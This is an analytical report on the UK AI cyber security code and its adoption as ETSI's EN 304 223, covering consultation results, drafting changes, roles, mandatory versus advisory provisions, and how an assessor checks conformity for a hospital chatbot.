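The call for views closed on 9 August 2024 with 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. The UK's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives the following results for the general questions.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
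| Do you agree with the stakeholder groups? | 109 | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| Is the code detailed enough to improve security? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Should the code include anything else? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Would the code have financial or other impacts on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Support for including each of the 12 principles ranged from 83%, for securing the supply chain, to 90%, for raising staff awareness.

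Some opponents of the overall approach saw no need for a new standard, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. The government answered both groups by pointing to the 80% in favour. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

DSIT changed the text in response to some objections. Many respondents disliked the term "data controller", which already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT replaced it with "Data Custodian". Others argued that "End-user" left out people and technology affected by AI they don't use. DSIT added a group called "Affected Entities", but defined it as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs. ETSI copied this definition, which is odd for a group meant to cover people whom AI affects.

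Few respondents gave cost figures. The UK government replied that a successful attack would cost more than good security, but it gave no figures either. It also declined to add provisions on ethics, bias and safety, which it considered outside the scope of a security code.

The most common request was for more detail, and the government's reasoning here is weak. It declined to add detailed sub-provisions partly because "a majority" had found the level of detail sufficient, but the figure was 45%, which is a majority only if "don't know" answers are excluded. Even among those who answered yes and explained their answer, the most frequent theme was a need for more detail, including sub-provisions. DSIT instead put the detail into a separate implementation guide, which it commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each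 version, and the guide later became the basis for ETSI's TR 104 128. This kept the code short but left most of the practical detail in a document that sets no requirements.

The thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, also came out of the consultation, in which a small number of respondents asked for requirements on the end of a system's life. DSIT agreed, noting that the OECD's definition of the AI lifecycle can include this stage and that the UK had supported a Council of Europe declaration that refers to that definition. There is no support figure for the principle because DSIT added it after the consultation.

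### What the redraft did to the provisions

The support figures apply to the draft, which DSIT then changed substantially. Principle 4, for example, had 84% support under the title "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks". It is now called "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", and most of its provisions are new or rewritten. The table compares provisions whose changes matter to an assessor. The provision numbers are those of EN 304 223, where the wording is the same as in the final UK code.

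| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Final text | Effect on an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of staff training | Organisations shall review it at least every six months | They shall review it regularly (5.1.1-1) | There is no deadline to check |
| Withstanding attacks | No provision | Developers and System Operators shall ensure that systems withstand them (5.1.2-2) | There is a new duty but no pass criterion |
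| Attack routes | Developers shall list attackers' motives and possible routes | No separate provision | The assessor can no longer demand this list |
| Safeguards around outputs | Developers and System Operators shall provide them through non-AI components and processes | They should make human oversight possible (5.1.4-1) | A duty has given way to a different recommendation |
| Restoring a system | System Operators shall be able to restore a known good state | They should ensure that this is possible (5.2.1-3.1) | A tested recovery plan is mandatory (5.2.2-5), but this ability is only a recommendation |
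| Cryptographic hashes | Developers should include them in their documentation | They shall release them with shared model components (5.2.4-1.2) | An easy check has become mandatory |
| Adversarial testing | Evaluations should involve red teaming or similar tests | Developers and System Operators shall test, by no stated method (5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2) | The assessor has to judge whether the tests were suitable |
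| Logging | System Operators should log all inputs and outputs | They shall log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Logging is mandatory, but its content is less exact |

DSIT cut red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would, because some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and because there was no agreed international framework for it. It removed the time limits for a similar reason. Both decisions make sense for a voluntary code that a small charity and a large bank might use, but they make conformity harder to assess, because "regularly", unlike a six-month limit, gives an assessor no clear line between a pass and a fail.

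Provision 5.1.2-2, the duty to withstand attacks, was not in the draft code, so respondents to the call for views could not comment on its wording. The UK government explains that it reflects wording "suggested by a few stakeholders". DSIT later tested the revised code with what it called "close stakeholders" in industry and government, but it published no results. The provision is one of the most demanding in the standard, yet it received less consultation than the advice about security newsletters (5.1.1-2.1), which was in the draft.

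The government's account of its changes helps explain what a provision was for, but it contains mistakes. According to the account, the provision on continuous monitoring of infrastructure, now 5.1.3-4, went from "should" to "shall", but the published code has "should". The provision on applying controls to identified risks, now 5.1.3-1.3, is the one that changed in this way. Where the account and the standard disagree, an assessor has to follow the standard.

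### What ETSI changed

ETSI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April 2025, less than 11 weeks after the UK published its code. It renumbered the provisions by lifecycle phase. Principles 1 to 4 became clauses 5.1.1 to 5.1.4, Principles 5 to 9 became 5.2.1 to 5.2.5, Principle 10 became 5.3.1, Principles 11 and 12 became 5.4.1 and 5.4.2, and Principle 13 became 5.5.1. The rest of each UK number follows a hyphen, so 8.2.1 is now 5.2.4-2.1. A company with evidence filed under the UK numbers can convert those numbers mechanically.

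The provisions of EN 304 223 are almost identical to those of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Every "shall" and "should" in a numbered provision is unchanged. Apart from spelling and references to the document itself, these are the differences an assessor might notice.

| Passage | UK code | EN 304 223 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the log of prompt changes (5.2.4-3) | Developers "may" share it | Developers "can" share it | None |
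| Security issues that pass between systems (5.5.1-1) | They "may" transfer | They "can" transfer | None |
| Protecting sensitive data (5.2.1-4) | No cross-reference | Refers to clause 5.2.3 for securing data | The clause covers the supply chain and has no such details |
| Checking data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1) | No cross-reference | Refers to clause 5.2.2 for open source | The clause has no provision on open source |
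| Opening of Principle 10 | Organisations "should" consider testing before deployment | A note on the same subject | The recommendation has no force, but 5.2.5-2 still requires testing |
| Definition of System Operator | Deploys AI | Deploys AI, maintains it, or both | A company that only maintains a system now has duties |
| EU AI Act | Not mentioned | Relates two roles to those in the Act | Readers get help in comparing the two |
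| Companies that only sell AI | A table places them outside the likely scope | No such table | The assessor has to apply the definitions of the roles |

The change from "may" to "can" preserves the meaning, because the UK government defined "may" as indicating that something is possible, which ETSI's drafting rules express with "can".

The two cross-references show how closely ETSI followed its source. They are not in the final UK code, but the UK government's draft of May 2024 had similar ones. In that draft, the provision on sensitive data referred to 6.2 and 6.2.1, on keeping environments separate, and the one on checking data referred to Principle 6 for open source. ETSI's committee probably worked from a version between the draft and the final code. Principle 6 is now clause 5.2.2, so the reference to open source leads to the intended clause, but the only related text there is an exemption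 for publicly available training data (5.2.2-3), not open-source models. The reference on securing data leads to the wrong clause. Neither reference adds a requirement, so an assessor can ignore both.

ETSI's changes to the roles matter more. Under the UK code, a contractor that kept a hospital's diagnostic system running but had not deployed it might have argued that it was not a System Operator. ETSI's definition removes that argument. ETSI also added that Developers "can be" providers under the AI Act when they put a system into service or place it on the market, and that System Operators "can be" deployers, and can also be providers if they change the system. Because "can" only expresses possibility, a company's role under the standard does not determine its role under the Act.

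The missing table concerned companies that sell AI models or components without developing or deploying them. The UK government considered them unlikely to be in scope of the code and referred them to its codes on software and cyber governance. Dropping the table does not give such a company any duties, because a pure reseller does not meet the definition of a Developer or a System Operator. But it can no longer cite an explicit exclusion, and it is a Developer if it adapts a model before selling it.

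ETSI also left out the UK code's relation to other codes. The UK government presented its text as an addendum to a code of practice for software, and in the call for views it expected organisations to follow at least that code and the one on cyber governance. EN 304 223 has no such companion codes, and it mentions "broader software security practices" in 5.2.1-2 without setting them out. A company can therefore conform to the standard without following either of those UK codes, and a customer who cares about ordinary software security needs separate evidence of it.

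ETSI also changed the glossary. The UK code defined an inference attack as one that retrieves sensitive information about training data or users from a model's outputs. ETSI dropped this entry and defined "inference" as a form of reasoning, although provision 5.1.3-1 names membership inference as an attack to consider.

### The vote on the European Standard

When ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification on 23 April 2025, it called the 72 provisions "trackable principles". They are trackable in the sense that a company can list them and record what it has done about each one, but an assessor may not be able to test them all.

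The national vote on the draft European Standard closed on 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard the same day. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December, and Slovenia published its own a week later.

After three months of national consultation, the provisions in EN 304 223 still match those in TS 104 223 word for word, and the faulty cross-references remain. The definition of End-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects, although the document is no longer that code. National bodies may have been content with the text, or they may not have examined it closely. The vote gave the document a higher status but did not make any provision easier to test.

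### What the standard cites

The only large difference between the technical specification and the European Standard is in their references. ETSI listed 21 documents in the specification as normative, meaning, in its words, that they were "necessary for the application" of the document. They included a responsible AI framework from Cisco, a software toolkit from Nvidia, a beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and both the second draft and the final version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is hard to see how a company could have applied all of these, or what an assessor would have looked for.

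The draft European Standard moved all 21 of the normative references in TS 104 223 to the informative list before the vote began. This was an improvement because it left the provisions as the only source of requirements. It is also a reason for a claim of conformity to name the edition, because TS 104 223 formally depends on those 21 documents.

EN 304 223 has 25 informative references: these 21, the AI Act, the international vocabulary for AI, and two ETSI documents, the guide and the conformance specification. The standard does not cite the problem statement, the threat ontology, the mitigation report or ETSI's report on security testing, TR 104 066. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists all four as informative references, so a reader following the standard's references reaches them only through the guide.

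The omission arose because the references at the head of each principle come largely from a bibliography that Mindgard compiled for the UK's draft, and that bibliography contained nothing from ETSI. The UK government mentioned in the same call for views that it had led the work on ETSI's report about data supply chains, yet neither its code nor the standard cites that report. ETSI removed the entries for Deloitte and Microsoft from the list but did not add its own technical reports.

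### The case for and against this route

Speed is the best argument for what the UK and ETSI did. The European Standard came just over two years after the NCSC's guidelines, and companies had a usable text for most of the final year of that period. A committee starting from scratch would probably have taken longer, and companies were already adopting AI without an agreed list of precautions.

The committee also received a text that had been through a public consultation, with responses from Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* describes the result as the first globally applicable European Standard for AI cybersecurity. It reaches further than a national code could, so a supplier in London and a customer in Tallinn can now work from the same provisions, free of charge.

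The consultation provides weaker support for a *European* standard. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America and 11% in Asia. Only 7%, or about five organisations, were in the rest of Europe. The national vote could have made up for this, but the text had already been an ETSI specification for months by then, and the vote changed none of the provisions.

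DSIT asked whether people supported each principle, and few people oppose, for example, securing the supply chain. It did not ask whether two assessors would reach the same verdict on a provision. Such agreement hardly matters for a voluntary code, but it matters a great deal once a customer relies on a claim of conformity.

On balance, the route from UK code to European Standard worked well for agreeing quickly on who should do what, but poorly for settling what counts as having done it. That needed another round of drafting with assessors, which neither the UK nor ETSI held before the vote. ETSI left the work to the conformance specification, which was still in development when the European Standard came out, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the UK technology trade association techUK.

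### Whether the UK has updated its code

The UK government promised to update its code and implementation guide to match ETSI's versions. In January 2026, techUK expected the update to the code soon. In May 2026, more than a year after TS 104 223 came out, the government's page for the code still listed no change since 31 January 2025.

The delay does little harm to a company that has followed the UK code, because its evidence for each numbered provision also serves for EN 304 223. But a statement that a company "follows the UK code" is not quite a claim of conformity with the standard. An assessor who receives such a statement should check whether a maintenance contractor now counts as a System Operator, and whether the company left anyone out because of the UK's table on vendors.

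## Deciding which provisions apply, which are mandatory and which are advisory

A hospital that runs an appointment chatbot does not have to meet all 72 provisions of EN 304 223. Some apply only to the company that built the chatbot, some apply only in circumstances that may never arise, and 23 are advisory. Before looking at evidence, an assessor has to settle what the system includes, who holds which role, and which provisions apply. A provision wrongly excluded at this stage is hard to notice later because nobody looks for evidence on it.

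### The system boundary

ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts, content or decisions, for objectives set by people. The definition helps to decide whether something is an AI system, but not which components belong to it. The hospital's chatbot might consist of a language model on another company's servers, a system prompt, a store of leaflets it retrieves text from, a web page, and a connection to the booking system. The hospital could count all of these as part of the AI system, or only some.

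Some provisions help an assessor set the boundary. Provision 5.2.1-1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to maintain an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, so the assessor can start there and follow the connections. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems, so the boundary has to include the chatbot's access to the booking system, even if the booking system stays outside. Similarly, the firm that built the chatbot can't inspect how the language model was trained, but it still has to assess the model's risks as an external component (5.1.2-4) and rerun evaluations on it (5.2.3-3).

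A narrow boundary makes conformity easier. If the hospital leaves out the booking connection, nobody checks the chatbot's permissions there, although that is where a successful prompt injection could do the most damage. The assessor should write down the boundary, the reason for each exclusion, and the versions of the model and the prompt, so that a later reader can tell whether the system in use is still the one assessed.

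### Assigning the roles

A Developer creates or adapts a model "and/or" a system, so a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is a Developer even if it has never trained a model. The hospital's chatbot involves the following roles under ETSI's definitions.

| Organisation or person | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the language model and sells access to it | Developer and System Operator | It created the model and runs it on its own servers |
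| Software firm that built the chatbot | Developer | It created an AI system |
| Hospital | System Operator and Data Custodian | It put the chatbot into use and controls the data that the chatbot reads |
| Contractor that keeps the chatbot running | System Operator | It maintains the system |
| Patients and receptionists who use the chatbot | End-users | They use it as consumers or employees |
| Patient who never uses it but loses an appointment because of it | Affected Entity | The chatbot's error reaches someone who is not a user |

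The last row follows the evident purpose of the category, since the wording of its definition is faulty.

The UK government's code has a table of common cases that can help classify organisations whose role is unclear, but one row could mislead. It describes an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a likely Developer. Such an organisation normally also deploys the system, which makes it a System Operator too.

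An assessor has to use the wording of each provision to decide whom it applies to. Most principles open with a line on the roles to which they "primarily" apply, but these lines aren't reliable. The one under Principle 2 names only System Operators and Developers, yet 5.1.2-5 puts a duty on Data Custodians. Principle 10 has no such line. Ten mandatory provisions apply only to Developers, eight only to System Operators and one (5.1.2-5) only to Data Custodians. The other mandatory provisions name several roles, name only "organizations", or leave the responsible party to the context.

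End-users and Affected Entities are included mainly as people to protect. The one exception is provision 5.2.1-4, which lists End-users among those who "shall" protect sensitive data. That makes sense for a receptionist with access to patient records, but an assessor can hardly examine a patient's conduct. Affected Entities appear only in provision 5.3.1-3, which recommends supporting them during and after an incident. No mandatory provision mentions people who don't use a system but suffer from its failure.

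An organisation with several roles has to meet the provisions for each role. If the hospital had built the chatbot itself, the duty to tell System Operators about threats that Developers cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) would still apply. The assessor would then look for that communication between two of the hospital's own teams.

When different organisations hold the roles, one organisation's claim of conformity covers less than a customer might expect. Under 5.1.2-7, a hospital that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence but only "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. The hospital can therefore conform as a System Operator while its supplier does not conform as a Developer, so a claim of conformity should name the role as well as the system.

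### Research systems and open-source models

ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research, with no plan for anyone to deploy them. A university that offers its students a chatbot has deployed it, so it falls within the scope. It is less clear whether the standard covers a company's research laboratory, whose staff are not academics but may also build prototypes that nobody will deploy.

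Prototypes that later become products are harder to assess. Some provisions apply at the start of a project, such as the assessment made when deciding whether to create the system (5.1.2-1). Others require records from that time, such as where public training data came from (5.2.4-2). A team that relied on the exemption may not have kept these records, and ETSI has no transitional rule for this case. Once the organisation decides to deploy, the assessor should treat missing records as gaps, even if they were not required when the work began.

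Open-source models are not exempt, and ETSI's definition of a Developer explicitly covers them. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), the department extended the definition to those who adapt a model, to reflect the open-source market. It also narrowed one duty to inform End-users (now 5.3.1-2.2) so that it covers security updates rather than changes in a model's functions, because respondents thought the broader duty would be difficult for open-source developers.

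Beyond that, ETSI says only that some provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to systems with open-source models. It does not list them but refers readers to the guide. One of the guide's examples is a small organisation that publishes a language model, and ETSI marks several measures as not applicable to it. Limits on API queries do not apply because users run the model themselves. A formal risk management framework does not apply because the team is small, not because the model is open source.

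An informative guide cannot waive a requirement. An assessor should accept "not applicable" only for a reason found in the provision itself, such as an unmet condition. Some requirements matter more for open models. Third parties redistribute copies of open models, so users especially need the cryptographic hashes that provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires.

### Provisions that apply on a condition

More than a dozen mandatory provisions apply only under a condition, often introduced by "if" or "where". Provision 5.2.2-2, for example, applies if a Developer offers an API to external customers or collaborators. An assessor can usually establish this from the company's website or contracts, but a chatbot on a web page is a borderline case. ETSI defines an API as a way for software systems to communicate, and patients type into the page themselves, but an attacker's script could send thousands of queries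 through it. ETSI notes in the guide that rate limits can also be relevant to user interfaces. This does not extend the provision, but the company should cover the attack in its threat analysis.

Whether 5.1.4-3 applies depends on the company's own analysis. Where human oversight is a risk control, Developers or System Operators have to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. The provision therefore applies if a threat table lists a person's approval as a defence, as the phishing company's did for its email assistant. For a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need help, ETSI suggests showing reviewers a summary of the reasons for each decision and letting them override it. A company that lists no human control has no duty under 5.1.4-3. If its staff still check outputs every day, the assessor should ask which risk those checks are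 meant to reduce.

Whether 5.2.3-2 applies is a matter of opinion. It covers System Operators that use or adapt models or components that are "not well-documented or secured", a term ETSI does not define. They have to be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and have mitigating controls (5.2.3-2.1), and share the documentation with End-users (5.2.3-2.2). A company that considers its component well documented avoids all three duties. However, 5.2.4-1.1 lists what a Developer's documentation should include, such as the sources of training data, the intended scope, the limitations and the likely failures, and it is hard to call a component well documented if its documentation omits most of these.

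Provision 5.5.1-1 applies only when a Developer or System Operator decides to transfer or share ownership of training data or a model. It then has to involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The sensible reading is that a seller must delete any copies it has no right to keep, since a literal reading would require it to destroy the model it is selling. For a new system, the assessor should record that the condition had not arisen by the date of the assessment, rather than "not applicable", because the company might sell the model later.

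### What the guide offers

The guide, TR 104 128, goes through the standard provision by provision. It quotes each one, describes the risk of ignoring it, gives one or more example measures, and usually describes how a measure might work in four scenarios. ETSI does not assign roles to the scenarios, so the roles in the last column are based on the standard's definitions.

| Scenario | What the organisation does | Likely roles |
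|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | A large enterprise, small shop, hospital or local council builds a chatbot on a provider's language model | Developer and System Operator |
| Fraud detection | A mid-size software company trains an open-access model further and hosts it to find fraudulent payments | Developer and System Operator |
| Language model provider | A technology company develops a model for text, audio and images and sells access through an API | Developer and System Operator |
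| Open-access language model | A small organisation develops a model for legal work and publishes it; a law firm and a rural development organisation use open-access models | Developer for the publisher; System Operator, and often Developer, for the users |

The scenarios are most useful for judging what is proportionate. For example, to keep staff informed about new threats, ETSI suggests that large organisations review training material at least annually, while a small one can log new developments and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. Some examples also give figures that are not in the standard. The chatbot's owner patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days, and gives users at least a month's notice of a model update. A company can adopt such figures as its own targets, but an assessor cannot impose them. Elsewhere ETSI left the figure blank,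 as in a limit of "X requests per minute".

ETSI states that the examples in its guide are not exhaustive and that organisations can meet the provisions in other ways. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the earlier UK version, also describes its scenarios as non-exhaustive. ETSI places conformity verification outside its guide's scope, though it suggests that the guide can inform a test plan. An assessor can use the guide to identify possible evidence, but not to determine how much is enough.

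The guide helps by defining "regularly" in terms of risk and operational needs. It can mean continuous to weekly action for high-risk cases, and quarterly or annual action for lower risks. The definition formally applies only within the guide, but a company can still use it to make provision 5.1.1-1, on reviewing training content, easier to check by setting an interval, giving a risk-based reason for it, and keeping a dated record of each review. An assessor can then dispute the reason or find a missed review.

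An assessment should quote the standard itself, because some of the guide's quotations differ from it. In 5.2.2-2, the guide has "appropriate controls" where the standard has only "controls". In 5.4.2-3, on monitoring a model's internal states, the guide recommends monitoring where operators "feel" that it would help, but the standard does not mention what operators feel.

### How many provisions are mandatory

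Sorting the 72 provisions in ETSI's final text by their verbs produces this split.

| Principle | Subject | Mandatory | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff awareness | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Secure design | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | Threats and risks | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Assets | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | Infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | Supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | Documentation | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
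| 10 | Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | Updates | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | Monitoring | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | Disposal | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 49 mandatory provisions also contain a "should": 5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1. Under 5.2.4-1, for example, Developers "shall" document their system design and maintenance plans but only "should" make the documents available to System Operators and Data Custodians. DSIT made sharing the documents a recommendation because some Developers might find it complicated.

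Principles 4, 9 and 12, on human oversight, testing and monitoring, contain 15 of the 72 provisions but 11 of the 23 advisory ones. The mandatory provisions are strongest on planning, record-keeping and informing people, and weakest on checking whether a system still behaves as it should. A company can conform without hiring an outside tester, analysing its logs or building in human oversight. This is a weakness in a security standard for AI, since new attacks appear after a system goes live. But it is smaller than the count suggests, because some mandatory provisions overlap with the advisory ones.

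### Five recommendations that matter most

Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. The main argument against making this mandatory is cost. Some respondents to the UK consultation also expected expertise to be hard to find, although DSIT reports that a study of the UK market found a significant number of suppliers with relevant services. ETSI suggests that small developers of open-access models recruit testers from the community, which is cheaper.

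The best argument for making independent testing mandatory is that attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past defences that had done well in their inventors' own tests. People who build a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. The requirement would be justified for systems that handle payments or medical records, but the standard has no risk classes that ETSI could use to limit it to them. ETSI also does not define "independent", so the assessor should record who tested the system, who employs them and whether they helped to build it.

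*Outputs that reveal the model or its data.* Under 5.2.5-4, Developers should evaluate outputs to ensure that users and operators cannot reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data. The provision concerns only an evaluation, which a Developer can carry out even if the result is uncertain. A duty to prevent all leaks would be open to objection, because no evaluation can prove that a model will never reveal a training record, and every answer reveals a little about the model.

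The people most at risk, such as patients whose records are in the training data, usually cannot test the model. Provision 5.2.1-4 already requires protection of sensitive data against unauthorised access, and a model that outputs a patient's record arguably breaches it. But a Developer may never discover the breach without testing for it. This recommendation has the strongest case of the five for becoming mandatory, at least where the training data are personal or confidential. Some of the remedies in ETSI's guide are simple, such as having a fraud model return risk levels instead of explicit results.

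Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and running new security tests on it. ETSI does not define "major", and a compulsory full retest could delay an urgent fix. However, a test result is evidence only about the version tested.

Mandatory provisions already require much of this. Developers must test every model, application and system they release to operators or users (5.2.5-1), and anyone who intends to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it (5.2.3-3). A new version of the hospital's language model therefore needs testing anyway. A further requirement would matter more for changes that don't look like a release, such as rewriting a live chatbot's system prompt or connecting it to another database. The assessor should ask how the company defines "major" and compare that definition with its list of changes since the last test.

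System Operators have to keep logs (5.4.2-1) but only "should" analyse them (5.4.2-2). Analysis takes staff time, and privacy can limit what the logs contain. For example, ETSI advises a chatbot's owner not to log full prompts and responses unless they are anonymous or necessary for troubleshooting.

But an unread log helps only after somebody has noticed an incident in another way, and gradual poisoning may give no other sign. The objection about cost is also weak, because the provision sets no method or frequency. An operator could start with an alert for when the chatbot fails to answer an unusual number of questions. ETSI already lists routine log analysis as an example measure for the mandatory provision on keeping logs. It should have made some analysis mandatory and let each operator decide how much to do.

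DSIT made 5.2.1-3.1, on restoring a known good state, a recommendation "to reflect feedback", without saying what the feedback was. ETSI says in the guide that restoration is not always possible and the company may have to train a new model, which is a good reason not to make the provision mandatory. A new model could be needed if the poisoning began before the oldest backup. A hospital that rents a language model also can't restore a version that the provider has withdrawn.

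However, 5.2.2-5 requires a tested recovery plan, and such a plan seems to need a known good state to recover to. A narrower duty would meet both concerns by requiring operators to be able to restore whatever they control, such as prompts, settings and stored documents, and to have a fallback for the rest. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests fallbacks such as a second provider or pre-written replies.

### The other 18 recommendations

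Most of the remaining recommendations add detail to a duty or extend it. The last column shows the closest mandatory provision.

| Provision | Recommendation | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-2.1 | Inform staff of new threats through several channels | Require staff to keep up with AI threats (5.1.1-2) |
| 5.1.2-5.1 | Encourage staff to report security risks | None |
| 5.1.3-3 | Get assurance from outside parties responsible for risks | Due diligence on providers (5.1.2-7) |
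| 5.1.3-4 | Monitor infrastructure continuously | Manage security risks (5.1.3-1) |
| 5.1.4-1 | Make human oversight possible | Support oversight that serves as a risk control (5.1.4-3) |
| 5.1.4-2 | Make outputs easy for people to assess | The same (5.1.4-3) |
| 5.1.4-4 | Verify that the Data Custodian's controls are in the system | Match the system's use to the data and controls (5.1.2-5) |
| 5.1.4-5 | Tell End-users about prohibited uses | Guidance on appropriate use (5.3.1-2.1) |
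| 5.2.2-6 | Agree cloud contracts that support compliance | Due diligence on providers (5.1.2-7) |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Put security details in the design documents | Document the design (5.2.4-1) |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record the source and date of training data | Document the origin of public data (5.2.4-2) |
| 5.2.4-3 | Log changes to prompts and settings | Keep an audit trail that includes prompts (5.1.2-3) |
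| 5.2.5-3 | Share test findings with System Operators | Report threats that Developers can't resolve (5.1.3-2) |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Check that outputs give users no unintended influence | Withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) |
| 5.3.1-3 | Support people during and after an incident | Incident management plan (5.2.2-5) |
| 5.4.1-3 | Help System Operators evaluate model changes | Notify them of security updates (5.4.1-1) |
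| 5.4.2-3 | Monitor the model's internal states where useful | Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) |
| 5.4.2-4 | Monitor performance over time | The same (5.4.2-1) |

Provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of prompts, which is almost as much as 5.2.4-3 recommends for them. A Developer that keeps no record of changes to its prompts therefore departs from the advice in 5.2.4-3 and probably fails 5.1.2-3 as well.

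### Recording a departure from advice

EN 304 223 does not require a company to explain why it departs from a recommendation. But an assessor of AI can borrow a practice from EN 303 645, ETSI's standard for consumer devices, under which makers must record a justification for each recommendation they don't follow. Recording justifications also fits the guide, where ETSI writes that organisations follow the recommendations unless these "are not appropriate".

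The assessor should list departures separately from failures. Each entry should give the provision, what the company does instead and why, and whether the assessor thinks the reason fits the facts. The entries for the hospital's chatbot might look like this.

| Provision | What happens instead | Reason given | Assessor's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-2.1 | The software firm's own staff test the chatbot | No budget for outside testers this year | Departure. The testers also wrote the system prompt |
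| 5.2.1-3.1 | The hospital can restore the prompt and leaflets but not the model | The provider withdraws old versions | Partial departure. Pre-written replies are ready as a fallback |
| 5.4.2-3 | Nobody monitors the model's internal states | Another company operates the model | Departure. The reason fits, since neither the firm nor the hospital has access |
| 5.4.2-4 | Nobody monitors performance over time | Patients' messages do not train the model | Departure. The reason does not fit, since the provider can change the model |

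The last two reasons come from the chatbot scenario in the guide. ETSI's reason for taking no action on 5.4.2-4 is poor, because a chatbot's behaviour can change without being trained on its users' messages. The hospital could detect a gradual decline at little cost by tracking how many conversations need a human to step in, as ETSI suggests elsewhere in the guide.

A departure from an advisory provision can also reveal a failure to meet a mandatory one. Suppose the hospital's threat table lists weekly log analysis as its control against tampering with the leaflets, and nobody does the analysis. This departs from 5.4.2-2, which is advisory, but it also fails 5.1.3-1.3, which requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they identify. The assessor should therefore compare each departure with the threat table before accepting the reason for it.

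## Checking provisions by documents and records

An assessor can verify conformity with 36 of the 49 mandatory provisions in EN 304 223 mainly through a record check, which uses documents and interviews. The other 13 need a system test. The standard does not sort its provisions by method of checking, and ETSI's guide leaves out verification, so another assessor could divide them differently. For example, an assessor could also run a small test of the provision on audit trails (5.1.2-3) by having someone change a prompt and then looking for the entry in the audit trail.

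| Type of evidence | Provisions | Records to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-1.1, 5.1.1-2, 5.1.1-2.2 | Dated course material; attendance by job |
| Risk assessments and threat models | 5.1.2-1, 5.1.2-1.1, 5.1.2-5, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.1, 5.1.3-1.2, 5.1.3-1.3 | The assessment behind the decision to build; the threat table and its revisions; the Data Custodian's approval |
| Inventories and audit trails | 5.1.2-3, 5.2.1-1, 5.2.1-2, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.4-1 | Asset inventory; version history; access review; design decisions |
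| Incident and recovery plans | 5.2.1-3, 5.2.2-4, 5.2.2-5, 5.4.1-1.1 | The plans; reports of exercises; the vulnerability disclosure policy |
| Supplier due diligence | 5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7, 5.2.3-1, 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1 | Supplier files; component lists; reasons for using poorly documented components |
| Training data sources | 5.2.4-2 | A list of public sources and their uses |
| Notices to users | 5.1.3-2, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.3-4, 5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.1, 5.3.1-2.2, 5.4.1-1 | Dated notices; user guides; release history |
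| Disposal records | 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 | Deletion logs; the Data Custodian's approval |

### Existence, completeness and adequacy

For each record, the assessor has to establish whether it exists, whether it is complete, and whether what it describes is adequate. The standard usually specifies which records must exist and partly defines completeness, but it rarely defines adequacy.

| Provision | What has to exist | What makes it complete | What makes it adequate |
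|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1 | A documented assessment before the decision to build | The business need, AI security risks and mitigation strategies | It is "thorough" |
| 5.2.1-1 | An asset inventory | All assets and the connections between them | Nothing on the level of detail |
| 5.2.2-5 | An incident plan and a recovery plan | Signs that the company tests and maintains both | Nothing on how well a test has to go |
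| 5.2.4-2 | A record of public training data | How the Developer got the data, where they came from and how the model uses them | Nothing on how precise the source has to be |

A few provisions do not require a document. Provision 5.1.2-1.1, for example, requires a Developer to include its Data Custodian in discussions about the data a system needs. Either a meeting invitation or consistent answers from two people who attended would show this, so the assessor cannot fail the Developer for keeping no minutes.

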